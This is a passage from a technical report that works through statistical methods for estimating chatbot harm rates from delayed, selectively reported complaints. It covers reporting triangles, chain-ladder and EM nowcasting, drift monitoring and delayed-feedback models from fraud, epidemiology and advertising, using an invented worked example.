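*Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2013) summarises the other cases. A monitor can detect a change in P(harm | x) without labels if P(x) changes too. If only P(x) changes, the monitor can raise a false alarm, for example when users start asking for more recipes. In the tax example, some users would probably mention the new deadline, which would change P(x). How often Zliobaite's undetectable case arises therefore depends on which features the company records and how closely they follow the cause of the harm.

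Solozobov discusses two proposed workarounds. One counts the cases near a classifier's decision boundary, and the other tracks disagreement between two classifiers. For fixed classifiers, both numbers depend only on the features, so the argument still applies. They can be better than a general feature monitor at identifying changes that matter, but only if the features change.

Averaging a classifier's predicted probabilities has the same weakness. The average rises if conversations move towards topics the classifier already rates as risky. But in the tax example it would stay the same, because the classifier would still apply the old relation between features and harm.

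Solozobov also tested label-free monitors on 590,540 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The test trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days of data and split the rest into five monitoring windows. The monitors tracked the features, the classifier's scores and its uncertainty, and the test combined their results into one score. Solozobov counted a change as detected when this combined score fell more than 0.05 below its value on the unaltered data.

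| Change made to the data | Windows with detection |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

The zero follows from the design, because the monitors never read the labels and the relabelling changed nothing else. The result therefore illustrates Zliobaite's argument but does not test it. It does show how large a change the monitors can miss, since the relabelling cut the fraud rate in the last window 17-fold, from 3.4% to 0.2%.

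The monitors' perfect detection of noise is less impressive than it looks because the noise did not harm the classifier at first. In the first window, the classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its alerts that are correct, was 0.178 without the noise and 0.179 with it. The noise reduced performance only later, and in the last window the score was 0.142 without it and 0.123 with it.

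Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days without new labels. With no drift, a score for the quality of the available evidence fell from 0.51 to 0.04 over that range. At day 60, the score was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 when the relation between features and fraud was changing. These scores come from decay formulas with chosen settings, so they do not measure how quickly real evidence becomes outdated.

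### Fraud alerts as selected labels

Card fraud resembles chatbot harm in that some labels come from investigators and others from complaints. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how these labels reach a fraud-detection system. Each day, a classifier ranks the authorised transactions by risk. Investigators can check only a few of the riskiest, which they do by phoning the cardholders to ask whether the payments were genuine. These calls quickly yield labels for recent transactions on those cards.

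Other labels arrive when cardholders dispute a payment, and the timing depends on how often they read their statements. The remaining transactions are either genuine or frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed. After a set period without a dispute, such as a month, the system labels them all "genuine by default" and adds them to the training data.

The quick labels are a biased sample because the classifier chooses which conversations get reviewed. If the chatbot company reviewed the 1,000 conversations its classifier rated riskiest and found 100 harmful ones, the harm rate among reviewed conversations would be 10%, or 50 times the true rate. Reviewers would rarely see harms that the classifier does not recognise, so next week's classifier would have little chance to learn about them.

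*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, an earlier paper by the same team (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), found that training one classifier on investigators' labels and another on delayed labels, then combining their outputs, produced substantially more precise alerts than pooling the data. The team attributes the improvement to a faster reaction to new fraud patterns. In the 2017 paper, they tested the approach on more than 75 million transactions over three years.

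That is strong evidence about finding fraud, but weak evidence about measuring how common it is. Investigators need the riskiest transactions at the top of the list. If every predicted probability were 20 times too low, the list would keep the same order and be just as useful to them, but a fraud rate estimated from those probabilities would also be 20 times too low.

The default label is easier to defend for card payments than for chatbots, because cardholders can see an unfamiliar payment on their statement, while chatbot users have no similar record to show them that they have come to believe something false.

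### What a classifier learns when silence counts as harmless

Suppose the chatbot company adopts the same default after six weeks. Its training data for one cohort then contain 100 conversations marked harmful and 999,900 marked harmless, 1,900 of which were actually harmful.

A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict complaints. With no false reports, the probability it estimates for a conversation with features x is

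P(complaint | x) = r(x) · P(harm | x),

where r(x) is the reporting probability for harms in such conversations. If r(x) is 5% everywhere, the classifier gives a money conversation a probability of 0.2%, when the true figure is 4%. Averaged over all 1,000,000 conversations, its predictions give 0.01%. The company could have obtained the same number by dividing 100 complaints by 1,000,000 conversations. More cohorts would make the estimate steadier, but it would still be an estimate of the eventual complaint rate.

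Advertisers developed delayed-feedback models for sales that happen days after a click. These models can correct for cases counted as negative only because a positive label has not arrived yet. They would help with the 25 complaints still to come after four weeks, but not with the 1,900 harms that nobody will report.

With equal reporting, the classifier at least ranks conversations correctly. Unequal reporting can reverse the ranking. Suppose the money conversations divide evenly between payments, where users soon notice a loss, and pensions, where they may not notice for years:

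| Topic | Conversations | Harms | True harm rate | Harms reported | Rate the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 25,000 | 500 | 2% | 85 | 0.34% |
| Pensions | 25,000 | 1,500 | 6% | 15 | 0.06% |

The overall reporting probability is still 5%, but the classifier would rate payment conversations almost six times as risky as pension conversations, although pension conversations are really three times as likely to do harm. Testing it on conversations held back from training would not reveal the mistake, because their labels contain the same error.

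The condition for a correct average is that, among conversations with the same features, those with labels are harmful as often as those without:

P(harm | x, labelled) = P(harm | x).

If this holds and the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the cases it rates at 4% are harmful, its average prediction over all conversations estimates the harm rate. Random review satisfies the condition, but complaints don't, because harm makes people more likely to complain. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids marking cases without complaints as harmless, but it also needs an assumption about reporting to estimate a harm rate.

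Replacing missing labels with the classifier's own scores can make estimates of its performance badly wrong. Prati and de Faria tried this on real card transactions after hiding most of the labels for cases the classifier had flagged as fraud. Using the raw scores in place of the hidden labels gave an F1 score of 0.947, when the true value was 0.012, because the scores agreed with the decisions they had produced. Calibrating the scores on the available labels lowered the estimate to 0.011. Both estimates came from a single run, and in repeated runs with delayed labels the calibrated version still underestimated recall by about 0.14.

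The other option is to model how cases are selected for labelling. In a simulation, Prati and de Faria revealed the labels of all the cases the classifier approved but only 10% of those it flagged. Recall calculated from the labelled cases alone was too low by 0.434 on average. They then weighted each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of being labelled, so each labelled case that had been flagged counted ten times. This reduced the average error to 0.030, although individual runs varied widely. Filling in the missing labels with calibrated estimates did slightly better, with an average error of 0.013 and much less variation.

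Both corrections assumed that, among items with the same classifier decision, the true label did not affect which ones were selected for labeling. Prati and de Faria also simulated a case closer to complaints, where flagged items had a 30% chance of receiving a label if they were truly positive and a 5% chance if they were truly negative. Recall was overestimated by 0.227 when the weights ignored this difference, but the error almost disappeared when they used the true probabilities. A company that selects conversations for review knows those probabilities because it sets them, but it does not know the probability that a harmed user will complain.

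## Estimating how many complaints are still to come

A company can learn from its older cohorts how quickly complaints arrive, even though it may not know how likely harmed users are to complain. If those cohorts received a tenth of their complaints in the first week, a new cohort with 10 complaints after one week will probably end up with about 100. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting and use it to estimate how many people are already ill but missing from the records. Insurers do the same for accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods of both fields, which are closely related.

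### The reporting triangle

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each cohort and a column for each week of delay. The table below shows running totals of complaints for the invented chatbot's six latest cohorts, each with 1,000,000 conversations.

| Age of cohort | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10 | 30 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
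| 5 weeks | 10 | 30 | 55 | 75 | 90 | |
| 4 weeks | 10 | 30 | 55 | 75 | | |
| 3 weeks | 10 | 30 | 55 | | | |
| 2 weeks | 10 | 30 | | | | |
| 1 week | 10 | | | | | |

The empty cells are weeks that have not happened yet. Because the filled cells form a triangle, epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle. Insurers call it a run-off triangle, and their usual way of completing it is the chain ladder method, which calculates how much the totals grow from each column to the next. If C(t, a) is the running total for cohort t at age a, the growth factor is

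g(a) = Σ C(t, a + 1) / Σ C(t, a),

where both sums include only the cohorts that have reached age a + 1. Five cohorts have reached week 2. Together they had 50 complaints after one week and 150 after two, so the first factor is 3. The others are 220/120 = 1.83, 225/165 = 1.36, 180/150 = 1.2 and 100/90 = 1.11.

The analyst completes the bottom row by multiplying its 10 complaints by each factor in turn, which gives 30, 55, 75, 90 and 100. The five factors multiply to 10, or 1/F(1), because F(1), the share of complaints that arrive in the first week, is 10%. Dividing 100 complaints by 1,000,000 conversations gives the analyst an estimate of the eventual complaint rate, 0.01%, five weeks before the cohort closes.

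Completing the other rows in the same way gives an estimate of 240 complaints about the past six weeks that are still to come, in addition to the 360 already received. The estimate assumes that new complaints will arrive at the same pace as old ones. It also relies on a single cohort for the last factor, so a real company should use a longer history than six weeks.

### How uncertain the estimate is

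The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If a company has received 10 complaints in a cohort's first week, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number is 4.8 to 18.4. Multiplying by 10 gives an interval of about 48 to 184 for the expected final total. The interval narrows as the cohort gets older:

| Age of cohort | Complaints so far | Multiplier | Estimated total | 95% interval |
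|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 10 | 100 | 48 to 184 |
| 2 weeks | 30 | 3.33 | 100 | 67 to 143 |
| 3 weeks | 55 | 1.82 | 100 | 75 to 130 |
| 4 weeks | 75 | 1.33 | 100 | 79 to 125 |
| 5 weeks | 90 | 1.11 | 100 | 80 to 123 |
| 6 weeks | 100 | 1 | 100 | 81 to 122 |

Most of the improvement comes by the third week. Some uncertainty remains after six weeks, even though the count is complete, because another cohort with the same harm rate and reporting probability would have drawn a somewhat different number of complaints.

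These intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the multipliers as exactly known and assume that users complain independently, which is doubtful if a news story prompts many to write in at once. A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson. Its variance is λ(1 + λ/φ), where λ is the mean and a smaller φ means more clustering. With a mean of 10 and φ = 10, the variance is 20, twice the Poisson value. New York City's health department chose this distribution for its 2022 mpox estimates after its experience with Covid-19, according to *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*.

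Multiplying also works badly when counts are very small. A chatbot with a tenth of the traffic would receive an average of one complaint in a cohort's first week. In 37% of weeks it would receive none, and the estimated total would be zero. A single early report can also make the estimate far too high. One model that Verbelen and colleagues tested on insurance claims estimated each day's accidents separately. Customers almost never report claims on Sundays, but one reported an accident on the day it happened, Sunday 11 January 2004, and the model estimated that 96,995 claims were still to come.

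### Why observed delays are too short

Averaging the delays of all complaints received so far underestimates the typical delay, because recent cohorts can include only short delays. The newest cohort, for instance, cannot yet contain a complaint that took three weeks. Statisticians call this right truncation. In the triangle above, the 360 complaints have an average delay of 2.8 weeks, counting a complaint in the first week as a delay of one, while the average in a complete cohort is 3.4 weeks.

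The same error affects the multiplier. Of the 360 complaints, 60 (17%) arrived within a week of the conversation, but the true share is 10%. Dividing the newest cohort's 10 complaints by 17% gives an estimated total of 60, which is 40% too low. The bias is worse when use is growing, because recent conversations account for more of the complaints. If the number of conversations doubled every week, 35% of the complaints received so far would have arrived within a week of the conversation.

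Growth factors avoid the problem because each one compares the same cohorts at two ages. An analyst working with individual complaints can correct for it by dividing the probability of each delay by the probability that the complaint would have arrived by now. If p(d) is the share of eventual complaints that arrive in week d, a complaint already received about a cohort of age a had delay d with probability

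p(d) / F(a).

In a two-week-old cohort, a complaint already received therefore has a 10/30, or one in three, chance of having arrived in the first week.

### Estimating complaints and delays together

Growth factors leave no room for other influences, such as holidays or changes in how many people use the chatbot. A statistical model can include them. Let λ(t) be the expected number of complaints that cohort t will eventually receive, and N(t, d) the number that arrive in week d. Verbelen and colleagues assume that the total follows a Poisson distribution and that each complaint's delay is then drawn from the shares p(d). It follows that N(t, d) has a Poisson distribution with mean λ(t) · p(d). The log-likelihood, which measures how well given values of λ and p fit the observed cells, is then

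Σ over t of [ −λ(t) · F(a) + Σ over d ≤ a of N(t, d) · log(λ(t) · p(d)) ],

where a is the current age of cohort t and a constant is left out. The analyst looks for the values that make this as large as possible. The difficulty is the product λ(t) · F(a), which means that the analyst cannot estimate totals and delays separately. A low count in a recent cohort could mean that few complaints will ever come, or that they are slow to arrive.

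With a complete table, F(a) would be 1 and the problem would split into two easy ones. Verbelen and colleagues therefore treat the empty cells as missing data and use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Choose starting values for λ and p.
2. Fill each empty cell with its expected count, λ(t) · p(d).
3. Estimate λ and p again, as if the completed table were real data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood barely changes.

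Suppose the delay shares are already known, with 90% of complaints arriving after the first week, and the newest cohort has received 10 complaints so far. The algorithm starts with 10 as its estimate of the cohort's final total. In each round, it adds 90% of the current estimate to the 10 complaints received. The estimate rises to 19, then 27.1, then 34.4, and eventually settles at 100, because 10 plus 90% of 100 is 100.

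For a table this simple, the growth factors give the same answer directly. EM becomes useful when λ depends on the number of conversations or the season, and p depends on weekends or holidays.

Verbelen and colleagues tested their model on liability insurance for private individuals at a European company. They fitted it to claims reported by 31 August 2004, then used records up to August 2009 to count the claims that had still been unreported. The model predicted 2,055.8 of these claims, and 2,047 arrived. The paper gives a 95% prediction interval of 1,697 to 2,145. The lower limit is probably a misprint for 1,967, since a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2,055.8 implies that value.

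The prediction was very accurate, but the conditions were favourable. The company had more than four years of claims to learn from, and only 1.2% of the claims from that period were still missing, compared with 40% of the complaints in the chatbot's triangle. People also have a financial reason to file an insurance claim, and the test leaves out any accident for which nobody ever filed one.

In the insurance data, claims dated the 1st or 15th of a month were unusually common and had unusually long delays, most likely because customers who reported late gave the date from memory and rounded it. A chatbot company can avoid this error by taking the date from the logged conversation.

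### Sharing information between cohorts

Estimating each cohort separately makes the estimates for the newest cohorts unstable. Chance alone could produce 4 or 16 complaints in the first week, which would give an estimated total of 40 or 160. If the previous ten cohorts all ended near 100, neither total is very plausible.

Bastos, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*, use a Bayesian model that takes neighbouring cohorts into account. Each cell has a negative binomial distribution, and the logarithm of its mean is

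log λ(t, d) = μ + α(t) + β(d).

Here μ is a baseline, α(t) describes how the number of cases changes over time, and β(d) describes the delays. Both α and β follow a random walk, so each value is likely to be close to the one before it. A low first-week count therefore lowers the estimate less than it otherwise would, but the estimate also responds more slowly to a real jump in harm.

To get a prediction interval, the program draws many plausible sets of parameters. For each set, it simulates the empty cells and adds them to the reports already received. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting totals. *An application of nowcasting methods*, a study of norovirus in England, points out for a similar model that a total calculated this way cannot be lower than the number of reports already received. This is an improvement on the intervals in the table above. After five weeks, the chatbot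 company already has 90 complaints, so the final count cannot be 80, although the long-run average still could be.

Bastos and colleagues applied their model to dengue fever in Rio de Janeiro, where fewer than half of cases entered the database within a week and fewer than three quarters within four weeks. In April 2012, an outbreak was under way, but dengue appeared to be declining in the raw counts. The corrected counts showed the outbreak, although some of the true weekly figures fell outside the 95% intervals.

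In the state of Paraná, the model gave a warning of severe respiratory illness two weeks earlier than the raw data did. The epidemic threshold was 64.6 cases a week. At the end of week 14 of 2017, the database contained only 59 cases for week 13, but the model indicated that the threshold had probably been crossed. The final count for week 13 was 71, and the raw data did not pass the threshold until the end of week 16. This single success does not show how often such warnings are right.

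### Machine learning inside the EM algorithm

In the models so far, the analyst has to specify in advance how each feature affects the counts and delays. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) uses a machine-learning model to find those effects. It keeps the EM algorithm but replaces the regression in step 3 with either a neural network or XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. Neither is guaranteed to improve the likelihood in every round, so each round continues from the previous round's model to keep the procedure stable.

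They compared the three approaches on simulated data, where the true values are known. They created 100 datasets of 10,000 observations in which all effects were linear, and another 100 that also included non-linear effects. XGBoost came closest to the true event rates and delay probabilities in both settings. But when all effects were linear, the ordinary regression scored better on the events reported so far, while XGBoost scored better on the complete data. Because a company sees only the reported events, it might choose the worse model.

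All three approaches filled in too few missing events for the most recent days. In the simulation, the last two days before the cut-off were also marked as the last or first day of a month, and the models wrongly treated the low counts on those days as a calendar effect. XGBoost corrected part of the error. A chatbot company could make the same error after releasing a new model version. All conversations with the new version are recent and have few complaints so far, so a program that uses the version as a feature may wrongly rate the new version as safer.

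Wilsens and colleagues also used records of Covid-19 cases in Argentina. They trained three models on 133,157 cases with symptoms starting by 1 October 2021 and tested them on 171,384 later ones. XGBoost predicted the delays best, with a negative log-likelihood of 524,863, compared with 566,421 for the regression and 585,407 for the neural network (lower is better). But reporting had become faster by the test period, and all three models predicted too many long delays. The records contained only confirmed cases, so the test is mainly evidence about predicting delays and provides little evidence about estimating how many people fall ill.

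The invented company has about 100 complaints per cohort, which is far less data than this. Growth factors or a small Bayesian model would probably work just as well. Machine learning is more promising for predicting delays from the content of individual conversations.

### A nowcast in use: mpox in England

When mpox, a viral disease, spread in England in 2022, the UK Health Security Agency had to judge each week whether the outbreak was growing, even though many recent cases were not yet in its database. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) describe the agency's model in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*. They first fitted a smooth curve to the reporting delays, correcting for right truncation (the absence of recent cases with long delays), then used it to estimate daily cases. The model also allowed for differences between days of the week.

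They compared estimates for the current day and each of the previous eight days with the final counts. The best version of the model was very well calibrated. Its 95% prediction intervals contained the final count 94% of the time, whether they dated cases by the swab or by the first symptoms.

The scores leave out some difficult cases. For symptom dates, they cover only July and August, because the recording of those dates was collapsing in June. Overton and colleagues also removed predictions more than 100 times too high, reasoning that anyone using the model would discard them by hand. These predictions came only from alternative versions of the model that did not assume a particular shape for the delay curve.

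### When complaints start arriving sooner

The most serious risk is a change in the delays. Suppose the chatbot company adds a complaint button, and users who would have complained anyway now do so sooner. Each cohort still receives 100 complaints, but 30% of them now arrive in the first week instead of 10%. The analyst sees 30 complaints, multiplies by the old factor of 10 and estimates a total of 300, so the estimated complaint rate triples even though harm hasn't changed.

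After one week, this looks exactly like a real tripling of complaints. The difference appears as the cohort gets older:

| Age of cohort | Complaints if they only arrive sooner | Estimate with old multipliers | Complaints if the total triples | Estimate with old multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30 | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| 2 weeks | 50 | 167 | 90 | 300 |
| 3 weeks | 70 | 127 | 165 | 300 |
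| 4 weeks | 85 | 113 | 225 | 300 |
| 5 weeks | 95 | 106 | 270 | 300 |
| 6 weeks | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

The two explanations predict 50 and 90 complaints by the second week, a large enough gap to tell them apart. An analyst should therefore keep every earlier estimate. If the estimates for successive cohorts fall as the cohorts age, complaints are probably arriving sooner than the model assumes, and if the estimates keep rising, complaints are arriving later. For example, a drop in the first-week share from 10% to 5% would at first halve the estimate.

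The simplest way to adapt to changing delays is to calculate them from recent data only. New York's health department used a two-week moving window for mpox diagnoses. A short window adapts quickly, but it contains fewer reports and cannot show delays longer than its own length, so a two-week window would be useless for complaints that take six weeks to arrive.

A model can also let the delays change gradually. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, do this using the chance that a report which has not yet arrived will arrive in the next period. For the invented chatbot, this chance is 10% in the first week. In the second week it is 22%, because 20 of the remaining 90 complaints arrive then. If q(t, d) is the chance for cohort t in period d, their model has the form

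log[ q / (1 − q) ] = γ(d) + (effect of the date of the event) + (effect of the date of the report).

The baseline γ(d) describes the usual delays. The effect of the event date can change from week to week, so the model can track a gradual shift towards faster reporting. The effect of the report date captures events such as a support office closing, which delays complaints about every cohort at once. The model still needs some data from after a change to detect it.

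A company that knows what changed can adjust its older records instead of waiting. During the mpox outbreak, laboratories added a day of processing on 30 June 2022, and the handling of weekend samples changed on 6 July. Overton and colleagues learned of this from the people who managed the data. They edited the older records as if the new procedures had always applied, for example by adding a day to each earlier delay. For cases dated by swab, this raised the share of final counts inside the 95% intervals from 91% to 94%. The average gain was modest because the change mattered mostly for a few weeks around early July. A chatbot company could do the same when it changes its complaint form, if the people who run the form tell the analysts.

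Delays can also appear to change because the mix of cases has changed. If a larger share of conversations concerns payments, where users notice losses sooner than with pensions, more complaints will arrive in the first week, even if the delays within each topic stay the same. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found that delays in a database of political violence varied systematically by country and type of event, and concluded that a single global delay model was inadequate. Bastos and colleagues compared eight models in Paraná, and the best-fitting one allowed delays to differ between health regions. If the chatbot had enough complaints, a separate triangle for each topic would solve the problem. With 100 complaints per cohort, a model that lets topics differ but pulls their estimates towards a common average is more realistic.

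False reports can also distort the delays. If ten users complain by mistake in the newest cohort's first week, perhaps after reading the same news story, the company will have 20 complaints and estimate a total of 200, which is 100 more than it would have estimated without the mistaken complaints.

### Choosing the longest delay

The triangle also needs a last column, which sets the delay after which no more complaints are expected. If the analyst assumes that complaints stop after four weeks, the growth factors multiply to 7.5, and the newest cohort's estimated total is 75 when the true total is 100. Unlike the error from a new complaint button, this error does not disappear as the cohort ages, unless someone notices that complaints are still arriving after the cutoff.

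In the mpox study, Overton and colleagues compared 30-day and 60-day windows. The window set both the longest delay the model allowed and the amount of data it used. For symptom dates, the 30-day window had a bias score of −0.265, which means its estimates tended to be too low. The 60-day window scored 0.035, close to the ideal of zero. The longer window also gave the model more data, so allowing for longer delays may explain only part of the improvement.

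Some studies set a cutoff and accept missing a small share of cases that arrive later. Wilsens and colleagues stopped at 21 days, which covered about 98% of the Argentine cases. Bastos and colleagues stopped at ten weeks for dengue, but at least a tenth of cases took more than nine weeks to arrive, so their totals may leave out a noticeable share.

Lison and colleagues advise dropping reports that exceed the maximum delay rather than recording them in the last period. Suppose the chatbot's maximum is six weeks and a complaint arrives after nine. Recording it in week 6 would add it to a cohort that is already nine weeks old, while cohorts that have just reached six weeks could not yet contain such complaints. Older cohorts would seem to have had more complaints by week 6 than newer ones, only because they are older. If the analyst drops late complaints, the result is the number of complaints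 that arrive within six weeks, and the company should describe it that way.

Eight weeks after launching a new product, a company cannot know from its own data how many complaints take three months to arrive, let alone how many lawsuits will follow after six months, as Brooks's did. It can assume that delays will match those of an earlier product or that the tail of the delay curve has a particular shape. Either way, the estimate of these late complaints and lawsuits depends on the assumption, so a narrow interval around the estimate would be misleading.

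### What the completed triangle measures

Even if the analyst solves all these problems, the result is the eventual complaint rate, not the harm rate. Without false reports, the growth factor from the first week to the second is

(N · h · r · F(2)) / (N · h · r · F(1)) = F(2) / F(1) = 3.

Both h and r cancel out of the growth factors, so the factors can't be used to estimate either one, and the totals still depend only on h · r. A chatbot that harms people in 1% of conversations, with 1% of harms reported, would produce the same triangle as one with a harm rate of 0.2% and a reporting probability of 5%. The completed total also includes any false reports.

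If the reporting probability were stable, complaints would at least show the trend in harm, because if the eventual complaint rate doubled, harm would have doubled too. Lison and colleagues make a similar point about the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Estimates of it stay correct if a constant share of infections is reported, but become biased if that share changes.

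This happened with mpox. Health teams at first used detailed questionnaires to find out when each patient's symptoms had started. As cases rose, the questionnaires became optional, and the share of cases with a recorded symptom date fell from over 90% before June 2022 to about 50% from mid-July. According to the preprint by Overton and colleagues, the number of recorded dates began to fall while the outbreak was probably still growing, and the nowcasting model at first overestimated the count. The model then adapted to the decline and kept projecting it into July, after the recording rate had stabilised, so its estimates became too low. Even a perfect nowcast would have estimated only how many symptom dates would eventually be recorded.

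*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in data on AI. It compared self-driving car incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing these cars. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Delay seemed a likely reason, since the database's reports came 170 days after the incident on average. But shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which was not statistically significant.

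A fixed shift corrects only crudely for delays that vary, and the database never had more than four incidents in a month, so chance alone would weaken the correlation. But the mandatory reports included as many as 22 collisions in a month. Many of those never made the news, so growth factors calculated from news reports cannot account for them.

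## Predicting which outputs will draw a late complaint

A nowcast estimates how many more complaints a cohort will receive, but not which conversations they will be about. If a company could predict that, it could review those conversations before the users complain. The closest well-developed methods come from online advertising, where advertisers often pay only if a click leads to a purchase or another agreed action, called a conversion. An advertising company has to predict the chance of a conversion to decide how much to bid for an ad space, but recent clicks are poor evidence because many of their conversions haven't happened yet. Google warns advertisers in its help page *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* that a conversion can take up to 90 days to appear, so recent ads may look less successful than older ones.

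Researchers usually test their methods on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, which records conversions for up to 30 days after each click. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60% of these conversions arrive within a day, 80% within a week and 90% within two weeks. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses part of the dataset, in which 23% of clicks led to a conversion. In the invented example, only 0.01% of conversations lead to a complaint.

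### Whether a complaint will come, and when

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) trains two models together, one to predict whether a click will ever lead to a conversion and one to predict how long the conversion will take. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) derives this kind of model in full, and the same steps work for complaints.

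Let c(x) be the chance that a conversation with features x ever draws a complaint. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, supplies c(x). Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a complaint that does come has delay d with probability density

k(x) · exp(−k(x) · d),

where k(x) is the speed at which complaints arrive and 1/k(x) is the average delay. A conversation whose complaint arrived after a delay d therefore contributes this to the likelihood:

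c(x) · k(x) · exp(−k(x) · d).

A conversation that is still silent after time e has two possible explanations. Either no complaint will ever come, which has probability 1 − c(x), or one is on its way and needs longer than e, which has probability c(x) · exp(−k(x) · e). Its contribution is the sum:

1 − c(x) + c(x) · exp(−k(x) · e).

Training searches for the feature weights that maximize the product of these contributions. Just after a conversation ends, e is close to zero and a silent case contributes a factor close to 1 whatever c(x) is, so it has almost no influence on training. After a long silence, the exponential term approaches zero, leaving 1 − c(x), the usual contribution of a negative case. A silent case therefore gradually comes to count as negative, at a rate that depends on its features.

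The same two terms give the chance that a silent conversation will still draw a complaint:

P(later complaint | silent until e) = c(x) · exp(−k(x) · e) / [1 − c(x) + c(x) · exp(−k(x) · e)].

For an average conversation in the invented example, c is 0.01%. If complaints arrive evenly within each week, their average delay is 2.9 weeks, so k is 1/2.9, or about 0.34 per week. The table compares the exponential model with the example's actual delays.

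| Weeks of silence | Complaints still to come, actual delays | Chance of a later complaint | Complaints still to come, exponential delays | Chance of a later complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.009% | 71% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.0025% | 25% | 0.0025% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0.0013% |

By comparison, a Criteo click that hasn't led to a conversion within a week still has about a 5.6% chance of doing so later. A conversation that hasn't drawn a complaint is also much more likely to have done harm than to draw a complaint later. After four weeks, the chance of a later complaint is 0.0025%, but the chance that the conversation was harmful is still 0.19%.

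The exponential model fits well at four weeks but badly at one week. In the model, complaints are most frequent at the start, but people need time to notice a harm, and complaints in the example peak in the third week. An analyst using this curve would think that 29% of complaints arrive in the first week, when the true share is 10%. If ten complaints arrived that week, the analyst would estimate a total of 34 instead of 100.

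Yoshikawa and Imai, working on the similar problem of predicting ad conversions, point out that real delays often follow a daily rhythm and differ between ads. They replaced the exponential curve with a more flexible one, a sum of many small bumps along the time axis whose heights depend on the features. This model predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real dataset, but it needs enough positive cases to determine the curve's shape.

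### Counting every case as negative at first

Estimating a delay for every case makes training slow and requires repeated snapshots of old data. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) predicted clicks on video ads at Twitter. They needed a faster method because even a five-minute delay in updating the model could seriously hurt its performance. Their system enters each ad into the training data as a negative case as soon as a user sees it. If the user clicks later, the system adds a second copy marked positive and leaves the first one in place.

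The resulting data contain too many negatives. If 25 of 100 ads eventually draw a click, the training data contain 100 negative records and 25 positive ones, so the positive share is 20% when it should be 25%. In general, a true probability p appears as

b = p / (1 + p).

One solution is to train on the uncorrected records and convert the predictions afterwards, using p = b/(1 − b). The other is to give each positive record the weight 1 + p and each negative record the weight (1 − p)(1 + p). In the example, the positives then count for 25 × 1.25 = 31.25 and the negatives for 100 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 93.75, so positives again make up 25% of the total. Since p is unknown, Ktena and colleagues use the model's current prediction in the weights. They show that the corrected training signal is zero only when the prediction equals p.

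Ktena and colleagues trained on 668 million ads, then tested the methods for a week on live traffic, ignoring advertisers' budget limits. Revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher with the weights than without a correction, and 54% higher with the conversion formula. A third correction, which treated silent cases as unlabelled, became unstable after two days. But on Criteo's data, neither the weights nor Chapelle's model clearly improved on an uncorrected logistic regression, probably because the researchers took their snapshot at the end of the dataset, when most conversions had already arrived.

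Double counting hardly affects the estimated complaint rate. A week of the invented chatbot's data would contain 1,000,000 negative records and 100 positive ones, and the correction would change the estimate from 0.009999% to 0.01%. Growth in use causes a larger error, because some of the positive records are for older outputs, from when the chatbot was used less. The weights correct for duplicate records but not for complaints that have yet to arrive.

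### Reweighting by the share that has arrived

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) corrects for the missing positives by weighting each click. A click whose conversion has already arrived gets a weight of one divided by the probability that the conversion would have arrived by now. A click with no conversion yet gets a weight equal to the probability that it will never lead to one. In a one-week-old cohort of the invented chatbot's conversations, each of the 10 complaints would count ten times, and each conversation without a complaint would count 0.99991 times. The weighted number of complaints is then 100, as with the growth factors, but the weights can differ between conversations.

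To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend that data collection stopped earlier than it did:

1. Choose a pretend deadline, for example a week ago, and drop all later clicks.
2. Among the clicks that have converted, mark which conversions came before the pretend deadline and which came after it.
3. Train a model on these marks to predict the chance that a conversion has already arrived.
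4. Train another model to predict which clicks that were silent at the pretend deadline are still silent now.
5. Apply both models to the current data, using the real time since each click.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the delay curve, but it does assume that all conversions arrive between the pretend deadline and today. This is false for the Criteo data with a one-week gap, because a fifth of conversions take longer than a week. The results still changed little when Yasui and colleagues varied the gap from one to seven days.

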